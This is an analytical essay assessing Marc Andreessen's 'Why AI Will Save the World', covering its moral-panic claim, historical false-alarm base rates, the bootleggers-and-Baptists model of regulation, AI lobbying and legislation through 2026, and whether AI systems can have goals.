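# The moral-panic argument in Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"

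## The essay and its charge of moral panic

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023 on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In nearly 7,000 words, he argues that artificial intelligence could improve almost everything people care about, and that the fear of it is a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the threat.

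Andreessen co-created the web browser Mosaic as a student, co-founded Netscape, and became known as an essayist in 2011 with "Why Software Is Eating the World". His firm, which invests in technology startups, backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME.

The essay followed a run of public warnings. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful AI systems for six months. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and was warning about the technology. At the end of May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their subject was existential risk from AI: the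 possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Much of the research meant to reduce that risk goes by the name of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. (Andreessen uses "alignment" mainly for attempts to restrict what AI may say.)

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World* (2023), three weeks after the essay was published, Andreessen explained why he wrote it. He thought the technology industry owed the public an explanation of its work. He also thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and that demands for new laws had gone too far for him to stay silent.

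### What the essay claims

Andreessen argues that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, from health and income to parenting, and that intelligence applied to science, medicine and energy has raised living standards about ten-thousandfold in 4,000 years. He expects AI to add to that intelligence, giving every child a patient tutor and every scientist and leader an assistant. He also predicts faster growth in productivity and wages, a golden age in the arts, and fewer deaths in war because commanders will make fewer mistakes. Because he expects such large benefits, he calls developing AI a moral obligation. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, accepts the rise in living standards but objects to the premise behind the forecast because people have also used their intelligence to build weapons, which Andreessen omits from his long list of its products.

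Andreessen then attributes the fearful public conversation about AI to a moral panic, which he says sincere campaigners spread and self-interested firms exploit. He considers five feared harms: that AI will kill everyone, that its output will ruin society, that it will take all the jobs, that it will cause crippling inequality, and that it will help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four as unfounded but accepts the last, which he proposes to address with existing criminal law and with AI used for defence. He adds that the greatest danger is that China will win global dominance in AI.

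The essay ends with a programme of five points:

- Big AI companies may build as fast and aggressively as they can, but governments must not let them achieve regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs, often by keeping out competitors.
- Startups may build just as freely, with no government assistance and no government protection for their larger rivals.
- Open-source AI, which anyone may copy and modify, faces no regulatory barriers at all.
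- Governments and companies together use AI to defend society against misuse, and also against disease, malnutrition and climate change.
- Governments, companies and scientists together drive American and Western AI to global dominance.

The essay's first three points, which call for freedom to build, depend on its rejection of the four harms. A government that took even one of the harms seriously would have a reason to slow some developers down and to ask whether "no barriers" is right for a model that nobody can recall once it is public. The essay makes its charge of panic before it discusses any of the harms, so by the time readers reach the arguments about killer AI or unemployment, they have already been told that the people who worry about them are hysterical.

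Andreessen has kept to this position. In October 2023 he published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described it as mostly a statement of faith in technology and aversion to regulation. In 2026 a16z re-released the podcast *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which he expands on the essay.

### What a moral panic is

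The British sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term "moral panic" its modern meaning in 1972, in a book about the public reaction to fights between mods and rockers, two rival youth groups, at English seaside resorts. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) quotes his definition. In a moral panic, a condition, episode, person or group comes to be seen as a threat to a society's values and interests. The mass media present it in a stereotyped way, editors, bishops and politicians man "the moral barricades", and accredited experts announce diagnoses and solutions. Some panics fade, while others lead to new laws. Cohen accepted that the mods and rockers fought, but he held that their fights were no different from the evening brawls of other young people over the previous decade.

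The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist in 1994. A moral panic, on their account, has five features:

- concern: heightened worry about a group's behaviour and its effects, visible in polls, media coverage and lobbying;
- hostility: the public comes to treat the group as an enemy of respectable society;
- consensus: at least a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious;
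- disproportionality: the worry exceeds what the actual harm would justify;
- volatility: the worry flares up suddenly and tends to vanish just as fast.

Andreessen defines moral panic more loosely, as a "social contagion" which persuades people that a new technology will destroy the world, or society, or both. He says it is irrational by nature and inflates what may be a legitimate concern into hysteria. This definition includes the sociologists' elements of concern and disproportion but omits the rest. The omission of hostility matters most, because the sociologists had in mind panics about people. Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, partly addresses this difference with the word "technopanic", a moral panic centred on a technology, but even his cases mostly involve the young: dime novels, comic books, films, music, video games. The AI warnings of 2023 fit this pattern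 only in part. Children were not their main subject, and although Andreessen complains that critics paint AI engineers as "reckless villains", he also notes that some of the people sounding the alarm had helped to invent the technology, whereas the mods in Cohen's account did not raise the alarm about themselves.

In both versions, an alarm counts as a panic only if public concern is greater than the danger warrants. Headlines, polls and Senate hearings are evidence of how concerned people are, but not of how much concern is warranted, which depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. So anyone who calls an alarm a panic has already estimated the danger or assumed an answer.

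In the classic cases of moral panic, somebody could estimate the size of the threat. Cohen could compare the seaside fights with earlier brawls, and Thierer, writing about digital media and the young, could point to falling rates of youth murder, robbery and assault. Thierer also borrows a definition of "threat inflation" from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who describe it as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". Applying that definition requires doing the disinterested analysis first. There are no comparable statistics for extinction caused by AI, so the estimate must rest on arguments about what AI systems are and how people will build and use them.

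Andreessen does have such an argument. He puts W for killer AI at about zero because he holds that a machine has no goals of its own. Calling the concern a "panic" doesn't help establish whether he is right. If he is, nearly any amount of concern is excessive and the word is fair, but if he is wrong, the same headlines might be proportionate or even too mild.

To his credit, Andreessen partly concedes this. He writes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, that the existence of a panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about", and that the arguments deserve consideration on their merits. Cruder versions of the moral-panic argument omit these concessions. Given them, the diagnosis of panic serves only to explain why so many people would believe the fears if they were false, and to warn that hysteria makes serious problems harder to handle. Thierer also makes this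 last point, arguing that technopanics often divert attention from worse risks.

In the Stratechery interview, Andreessen gives an example that fits awkwardly with his diagnosis of moral panic. He says that a16z was, he thinks, the first company in the United States to take COVID seriously, and that news outlets attacked its signs forbidding handshakes as xenophobic. He describes the original COVID hysteria as the claim that concern about the virus was racist, and thinks that hysteria on the other side later produced useless restrictions. An observer in early 2020 could not have told from the intensity of the public argument alone whether people feared the virus too much or too little. The other hysterias he lists there are witch burnings, Joan of Arc, the Russian Revolution and the rise of Nazism. They are good evidence that crowds become irrational, but none of them is a false alarm about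 a technology, and people who were alarmed by Nazism in the 1930s were right.

### The argument from past panics

Besides the definition, Andreessen offers history. Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the Internet, has set off a moral panic.
2. Those panics proved wrong.
3. AI is a new technology that matters, and it has set off a panic.
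4. So the panic about AI is probably wrong too.

Andreessen states the first and third premises outright. He mostly leaves the second to the reader, remarking that history makes the pattern "vividly clear", and he uses the pattern to suggest the conclusion.

If the first premise is literally true, the probability of a panic is 1 whether a technology is dangerous or safe, so a panic about AI should not change anyone's estimate of its danger. This helps Andreessen against people who treat the sheer volume of warnings as proof of danger, but it doesn't support the conclusion that AI is safe. For that he needs the second premise, which requires a count of how past alarms turned out.

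Andreessen's evidence for the count is the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper articles warning about new technologies. Daily Maverick's *We're not all going to die*, an opinion piece friendly to Andreessen, mentions articles on typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, some from the nineteenth century, and calls all of them amusing in hindsight. In a marginal note, Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. He also notes that Andreessen admits to "bad outcomes" but names none at that point. Jacobs is objecting to the sampling, not siding with the people Andreessen calls doomers, and he sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone.

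Scott Alexander examined the same form of argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in an essay on what he calls the "coffeepocalypse". He was responding to the argument, made in an online thread, that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and coffee was fine. Alexander considers several ways to make the argument work. It could rest on the claim that most technologies do not go wrong, but people also use it about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. It could rest on the claim that prophecies of doom always fail, but many prophecies of mass death came true. Or it could mean only that one failed warning shows that warnings can fail, which is correct but refutes only somebody who claimed to be 100% certain.

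The version of the argument that Alexander takes most seriously uses the coffee story to remind listeners of other false alarms, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, so that they assume AI is one more. Alexander replies that people worried too little about tobacco, lead in petrol and OxyContin until each had hurt a great many people. The false alarms are a useful guide only if needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander puts the task of showing this somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle". He also applies this criticism to a story told on his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often recounts that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had enjoyed that story, but admits that it makes the same kind of argument as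 the one about coffee.

Andreessen's argument is better than the coffee thread's because he claims a pattern across many technologies and allows for exceptions. Alexander's demand that such arguments compare frequencies still applies to it.

Another reply is that the old alarms were correct. The blogger Algon made this case in October 2025 on the Substack algon33, concluding from the standard examples that "the doomers were right". Coffee houses did breed revolutionaries, machines did put textile workers out of work, and writing did reduce the habit of memorising long poems, as Socrates had feared. In Algon's view, television and the Internet also damaged people's ability to read complex works. The first two claims are reasonably well supported, but Algon gives no data for the one about reading. Algon adds that the doomers got details wrong, overstated the damage ("coffee shops will destroy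 society") and missed benefits that outweighed the losses.

This finding weakens the second premise as people usually understand it, because something feared often did happen. Yet it fits Andreessen's own wording rather well, which describes a legitimate concern that has been inflated. If past alarms were typically right about the direction of an effect and wrong about its size, that record is a reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts about AI, including extinction, but a poor reason to dismiss the milder ones about jobs or misuse.

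### How often are alarms false?

The best defence of Andreessen relies on a base rate, the share of past alarms that proved false, rather than on anecdotes. Someone who knows nothing else about a new alarm should start from that share, and a fair amount of academic work suggests that it is high for new media. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, finds the same worries returning with novels, radio and smartphones, and concludes that the research money they attract is often spent inefficiently. *The representation of adolescent social media use* (2025) traces claims of addiction from "reading addiction" in the eighteenth century to "radio addiction" in the 1940s, and then to television and games. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a critique of psychology's own record, makes the stronger claim that once most people have adopted a technology, early concerns turn out to be first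 overinflated and then inaccurate.

This literature also identifies causes of alarm. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that personal experience with a technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young, which suggests that some alarm comes from unfamiliarity. Thierer adds nostalgia, the gap between generations, the market for bad news, and special interests that gain from fear. If alarm has so many sources other than danger, it is weak evidence of danger. Thierer filed his April 2023 reply to the pause letter under the heading *Technopanics & the Precautionary Principle* on the blog Technology Liberation Front. A year later, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) called 2023 and 2024 banner years for panics about AI.

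The defence succeeds as a caution against taking alarm at face value, but its choice of comparison seriously weakens it as an estimate of the danger from AI. Novels, radio and games are media, and people mostly feared that they would corrupt children. Few people who signed the extinction statement were worried about that. A comparison with industrial and chemical hazards gives a very different picture. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case studies on early warnings, and Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings* lists asbestos, benzene, PCBs and the chemicals behind the ozone hole among the subjects. In their chapter in the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) note that most of the cases are "false negatives", where warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

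Hansen and Tickner also looked for false alarms, examining 88 cases in which critics alleged that a government had regulated a harmless thing out of excessive caution. According to Irish Environment's summary, only four were false alarms: the US response to swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. In about 30, the evidence showed a real risk. In the rest, the science was still unsettled or there were problems in how people had defined the risk. The false-alarm rate of under 5% should not be applied to AI either, because the agency set out to study missed warnings, and the 88 cases are a list of critics' complaints about regulation, far from a random sample of everything people have feared.

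An example with invented numbers shows how far this kind of selection can distort a base rate. Suppose history contains 200 public warnings about technologies, of which 60 proved right and 140 proved wrong, so 30% were right. One collector looks for warnings that are funny in hindsight. She keeps half of the wrong ones and, by accident, one in twenty of the right ones. A second collector looks for lessons from neglected warnings and keeps half of the right ones and one in twenty of the wrong ones.

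| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Collection of funny warnings | 3 | 70 | 4% |
| Collection of neglected warnings | 30 | 7 | 81% |

Every item in both collections is genuine, but readers of the first will conclude that warnings are almost always foolish, and readers of the second that they are usually sound. The odds of right to wrong in a collection equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the inclusion rates for right and wrong warnings. For the first collector, this gives 60/140 × 0.05/0.5 = 3/70. Someone who knew the ratio of inclusion rates could recover the true odds. But if she had kept no correct warnings, her readers would find that 0% were correct whether the true figure was 1% or 90%, and no correction would be possible. Jacobs is in effect asking whether the Pessimists Archive also leaves out every correct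 warning.

A fair count would need a list of warnings drawn up before the outcomes were known, and a rule for scoring the half-right ones that Algon describes. Even that list could not show how often warnings of extinction come true, because only a species that survived could consult it. A low base rate would not settle policy either, because a 5% chance that a warning is right matters little if the harm is wasted afternoons and a great deal if it is mass death. The base rate is also only a starting point for an estimate. Someone who knows only that somebody has warned against asbestos can do no better than the general record of warnings, but someone who has read the studies of asbestos workers should go by the studies.

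## Baptists, bootleggers and cults: judging a warning by its source

Besides citing past panics, Andreessen asks who is raising the alarm about AI and what they stand to gain. He borrows an economist's model, "bootleggers and Baptists", in which some people support a rule because they believe in it and others because they profit from it.

### Yandle's model of regulation

The American economist Bruce Yandle introduced the model in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. More surprisingly, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared that the council would remove them. Yandle concluded that he should ask what each party gained from a rule. Firms want protection from competition, new technology and losses, while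 regulators want rules that are simple to enforce and do not annoy legislators.

Yandle's example is the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't need to coordinate. Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and bootleggers shared some of their expected profits with the politicians. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he adds that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone, and that Baptists also help bootleggers by monitoring enforcement.

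The model also predicts what form the rules will take. A bootlegger would back a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking, because he wants less competition and doesn't object to alcohol. Yandle therefore checks whether a law prescribes a particular technology instead of a result, treats new plants more strictly than old ones, or exempts existing firms through a "grandfather clause". His best example is a 1977 American rule that required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Producers of dirty eastern coal welcomed the rule, as did most environmental groups, but miners of cleaner western coal had no reason to.

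Sometimes a rule benefits producers simply by limiting output. In the early 1990s, protection of the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared and its quarterly earnings rose 81% in a year.

### Andreessen's version

Andreessen moves the story from Sunday closing laws to national Prohibition in the 1920s, but this changes little about it. His Baptists are the people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from startups and open-source competitors. He also counts as bootleggers the critics whose universities, think tanks, activist groups or media outlets pay them, in his words, "to attack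 AI".

This second group does not fit the model. Yandle's bootlegger profits from the restriction itself, because it removes his competitors. A salaried safety researcher gains no market when a law passes, and might even lose funding if the law solved the problem. She may well gain from continued alarm, but that incentive does not help predict which firms a law will favour. In a 2014 book, Yandle and a co-author did allow for bootleggers who fund Baptist organisations, but the researcher would then still be a Baptist, and the bootlegger would be whoever paid her in the hope of a profitable rule.

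Andreessen also changes the ending of Yandle's story, in which both groups gain because the Baptists get their Sunday closing. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers win and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. Yandle builds on work by the economist Sam Peltzman, who held that regulators must balance competing demands and so serve at least part of the public interest, a view that makes regulatory capture a matter of degree.

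Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, as a precedent. He writes that reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. Their size alone doesn't show that they co-opted it, because several had absorbed failing rivals during the crisis, before the law existed. Dodd-Frank also put its toughest capital and stress-test requirements on the largest banks. Andreessen's claim is more plausible if it concerns the fixed costs of compliance, which are a heavier burden for small banks. But he doesn't try to show that the big banks grew faster than they would have without the law, which his argument requires.

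### Captured rules and false warnings

Even a clear case of regulatory capture does not show whether the original warning was true. Yandle observes that drug companies with approved products benefit when consumer groups demand a cautious approval process. It does not follow that unapproved drugs are safe. Similarly, AI companies might profit from a licensing law whether or not advanced AI could kill people.

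Andreessen therefore needs separate evidence for his claims that firms will capture AI regulation and that the warnings are false. Yandle's model makes the first claim more likely but has no bearing on the second. Andreessen accepts this when he writes that the bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right", and he adds that impugning people's motives is not sufficient. If the Baptists are right, though, having no rules would protect competition but leave the danger in place. The risk of capture is then a reason to write the rules carefully, for example by putting the burden on the largest developers.

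The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Bulverism, a word coined by C. S. Lewis, is assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what led him to the mistake. Andreessen is not a pure Bulverist, because he does argue that killer AI is impossible. But he devotes only a couple of paragraphs to that argument, and then far more to the psychology of the people who disagree.

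Listeners can fairly consider a speaker's interests when they have to take his word for something. If an executive says that an unreleased model is alarmingly powerful, outsiders cannot check, so it matters that he is also raising money. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous. An independent researcher would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if it were dangerous and 0.3 if it were safe, so her warning triples the odds and raises the estimate to 25%. A researcher whose salary depends on alarm would issue one with probability 0.95 if it were dangerous and 0.8 if it were safe. His warning multiplies the odds by only about 1.2 and raises the estimate to just under 12%, so it is nearly worthless as evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety.

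When an argument's premises are public, listeners can check it without trusting anyone, so the speaker's interest in the outcome is at most a reason to look harder for what he has left out.

### Guilt, salaries and cults

Andreessen says he would not normally question the motives of people who fear killer AI, but that their position is so extreme and unscientific that he will. He offers three explanations for their position.

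Andreessen aims one argument at people who build or fund AI while warning about it. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this account, warning of catastrophe is a way of boasting about one's work, and the builders' actions show what they really think. The mismatch between their words and actions is a fair reason to question their sincerity. But AI executives often give another possible explanation, which is that they expect others to build the technology anyway and think they will be more careful. The Oppenheimer example also weakens Andreessen's case, because Oppenheimer was right that the bomb was dangerous, whatever his remorse did for his reputation.

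The explanation does not fit Geoffrey Hinton very well either. He left Google and then warned about a field he had helped create, which is closer to what lawyers call a statement against interest. He may have enjoyed the attention, but he already had plenty of credit.

Andreessen next claims that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers", so the public should discount what they say. Some discount is reasonable, for the reason in the example above. But while salaries can shape beliefs, people who already think AI is dangerous are also more likely to take jobs studying the danger. Nearly everyone who knows a hazard well has been paid to study it, including asbestos researchers. In his notes on the essay, Jacobs followed Andreessen's link to one group supposedly paid to attack AI. He found researchers already employed at Stanford whose project had reported many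 benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

Andreessen's last explanation is that "AI risk" has become a cult. He takes a definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of the world, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. The transformation is the arrival of AI, the dramatic events that might prevent it are bans and airstrikes, and the "new, purified world" is one with AI bans. The last of these fits poorly, because a world with AI bans is much like the world of a few years ago. The rest of the definition would fit Andreessen's own essay about as well, since the essay describes an imminent technology that transforms every part of life and a "straight spiral up to a material utopia".

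Still, the charge has some merit. Many of the early writers on AI risk knew each other, lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and read the same websites. Agreement among people who have persuaded one another is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view independently. This is a reason to give less weight to the number of people who agree, but it does not show an error in anything they wrote. Andreessen himself says that the movement includes "some actual industry experts".

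### Did the alarmed call for violence?

Part of the cult charge is that AI-risk believers are "already calling for physical violence". Andreessen links to a TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. The article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), proposes shutting down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and capping the computing power anyone may use for training, with no exemptions for governments or militaries. States would sign agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere and would track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement were building a cluster, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

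*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* also calls for nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs. It says diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

So Andreessen is right about the airstrikes. He is wrong to list "nuclear war" among the restrictions these people want, since Yudkowsky proposes only to accept a risk of it. Nothing in these passages calls for the "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" that Andreessen includes in his definition of a cult. The headline of Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* (2023) is more accurate, given Yudkowsky's order of priorities. The article objects that Yudkowsky wants people to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the nuclear war his policy might cause.

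The violence in question is military action by states, not attacks by private citizens. One reader commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed out that the threat extends to countries that never signed the treaty, so Yudkowsky's supporters understate it when they describe it as ordinary treaty enforcement. The proposal is extreme, and it is Yudkowsky's own. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause, and the statement on extinction proposed no policy beyond making the risk a global priority. Jacobs, no admirer of Yudkowsky, calls him "scarcely a typical critic of AI".

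### Andreessen's own interests

Andreessen judges safety researchers by what they gain from their warnings, and the same test applies to him. His firm, a16z, earns money when technology startups grow. It has invested in OpenAI and in the French company Mistral, which releases models that anyone may download. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) names a16z as a major venture capital firm in AI. A programme with no barriers for startups or open-source developers would suit such an investor.

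Andreessen has since spent heavily on that programme. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on American elections), started in August 2025 with money from a16z, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other technology investors. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that the network had $100 million and meant to defeat candidates who favour stricter regulation. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its targets include state AI rules and the lawmakers who promote them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

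Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supports a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions to a linked nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, though Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

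AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's wider count of gifts from AI companies and their leaders, including money for groups that do not disclose their donors, is over $180 million. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that most of the AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races went to losing candidates, and Stan reports that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. This is some evidence against Andreessen's unqualified claim that the bootleggers win.

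Andreessen's investments in AI don't refute his essay. If "AI doesn't have goals" is a good argument, it remains one when an AI investor makes it. But readers who discount a researcher's testimony because of a university salary should discount Andreessen's forecasts of utopia more, because he has more money at stake.

### Has anyone captured AI regulation?

Andreessen had a basis for his suspicion when he wrote the essay. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. An established firm can survive a licensing rule that might put a newcomer out of business.

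The laws that followed fit the prediction less well. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. The law requires no licence, prescribes no technology and does not exempt firms already in the market. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, and a16z argued against state-by-state regulation of AI.

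A cynic could still call Anthropic a bootlegger. It had been publishing a safety framework since 2023, so the law required its large rivals to do what Anthropic already did. In Yandle's terms, Anthropic resembles a manufacturer who favours a standard that its own factory meets. But the law would give it an advantage over OpenAI or Meta, whereas Andreessen predicted a cartel that would shut out startups and open-source developers.

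In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, made Andreessen's accusation against Anthropic. He wrote that the company was running a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering, and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. He was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Jack Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders. Clark describes AI systems as "a real and mysterious creature" and admits to being deeply afraid, though also optimistic. He wants the public to force AI companies to disclose data on jobs, child safety and misaligned systems. He also questions motives, remarking that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool.

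Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies below the revenue threshold, and that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is in the law, so it answers the charge as far as SB 53 is concerned. The second point is weaker, because a company can want many small customers and still prefer that none of them grows into a competitor.

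Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Leading the Future wants federal law to override stronger state laws, but none of the three would do so. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act deserves Andreessen's suspicion most, because it would require approval before the release of an advanced model, much like the drug approvals in Yandle's example. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. Yandle thought that industries found it hard to use court liability to their advantage, because judges are unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down.

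The newest case is harder to judge. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that on 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. An agreement among leading producers to restrain their output resembles a cartel, and the spotted owl case shows that such restraint can be profitable. But a cap on ability would bind the most advanced laboratories first, including OpenAI, and give the others time to catch up. Much depends on who would judge the safeguards and whether a small company could afford to demonstrate them.

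Brockman does not fit neatly into either of Andreessen's categories. He and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the network that campaigns for light regulation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he had told staff he had no plans to give another $25 million. Andreessen expected the heads of large AI companies to seek barriers against startups. But Brockman, OpenAI's president, joined the startups' best-known investor in paying to oppose regulation, while Anthropic paid to support it.

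### The Dial of Progress

In June 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes extinction from AI seriously, offered a charitable explanation for why an intelligent writer like Andreessen relies so heavily on insults. He suggested that Andreessen believes public debate cannot handle nuance, so society in effect has a single "Dial of Progress" that governs housing and energy as well as AI. In this view, any talk of risk turns the dial down everywhere, and the resulting rules favour insiders without preventing the real dangers. Someone who believes this will cheer for progress as loudly as possible and worry little about whether each argument is sound.

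Mowshowitz thinks the theory is partly true, and he would turn up the dial of progress if he could. He still asks both sides to stop choosing arguments by whom they help, because a narrow danger needs a targeted remedy, and designing one requires attention to detail.

Some of his readers rejected even the partial version. One called it a story people tell themselves to feel clever about dumb shouting, and argued that believing it helps make it true. In this reader's account, officials during the COVID pandemic assumed the public could not follow a message about scarce masks and announced that masks did not work. The theory is also a guess about motives, kinder than "you are in a cult" but no easier to check. It fits the essay imperfectly, since Andreessen separates the risk of misuse, which he accepts, from the four harms he rejects. If the theory is correct, it excuses him but leaves readers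 little reason to trust any particular claim in the essay.

The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 fits the theory better. Andreessen wrote that his enemies were "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and he grouped together existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, the precautionary principle and risk management as examples. He also called it a form of murder when people die because AI that could have saved them was held back.

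## Whether AI can have goals that endanger people

Andreessen's near-zero estimate of the danger from killer AI rests on one short passage, where he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". A category error is the mistake of attributing to something a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as weight to the number seven. If he is right, AI cannot decide to kill humanity, so nobody needs to estimate the probability that it will.

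His argument has four steps:

1. Living beings have goals because billions of years of evolution prepared them to compete for survival.
2. AI is not alive. It is "math – code – computers", which people build, own, use and control.
3. So AI has no goals.
4. So AI will not decide to kill anyone.

The first step explains only where animals got their goals, but to reach the third, Andreessen needs the stronger claim that goals cannot come from anywhere else. Readers who find the fourth step reassuring are adding their own assumption that AI will not kill people unless it decides to.

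### Goals without evolution

Andreessen defended the first step at more length in the Stratechery interview. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, who mostly agrees with him, asked why people should not fear a more intelligent entity, given that humans put chimpanzees in zoos. Andreessen answered that chimpanzees and people both evolved, that evolution works through conflict, and that people are therefore "wired for combat". He said machine intelligence has no such history, only "what we design into it". Thompson offered some support for this, saying that human drives come from the older parts of the brain and intelligence from the neocortex, which evolved later, so an AI might resemble a neocortex on its own.

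This is a good argument against one common fear. People imagine a powerful machine as a conqueror because the conquerors they know about were human, and solving equations does not require a taste for domination. But developers do not design a modern AI model's behaviour the way an engineer designs a toaster. They write a training program that measures how far the model's output falls short of a target, then adjusts the model's billions of numerical parameters slightly to reduce the shortfall:

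θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the measured shortfall (the "loss") and η for the size of the adjustment. After many repetitions, the model does things that no programmer specified. Language models also learn from human-written text, so they can reproduce patterns that include evolved human motives.

The formula describes what the training procedure does, but it doesn't settle what the finished model pursues, if anything. Some critics therefore move too quickly when they conclude from it that a model wants to minimise its loss. Evolution similarly favoured genes that spread, yet people use contraception. Still, the formula shows why "it is code" is a true description that predicts little about behaviour. Andreessen was still using that description two years after the essay, when he and Ellis discussed on a podcast why AI is best understood as code (Andreessen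 and Ellis, 2025).

### What a chess program wants

A chess program looks ahead from the legal moves, scores the positions that could follow, and plays the move with the best score. If its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. It has no feelings and doesn't want to win the way a hungry person wants food, but assuming that it is trying to win helps an opponent predict its moves.

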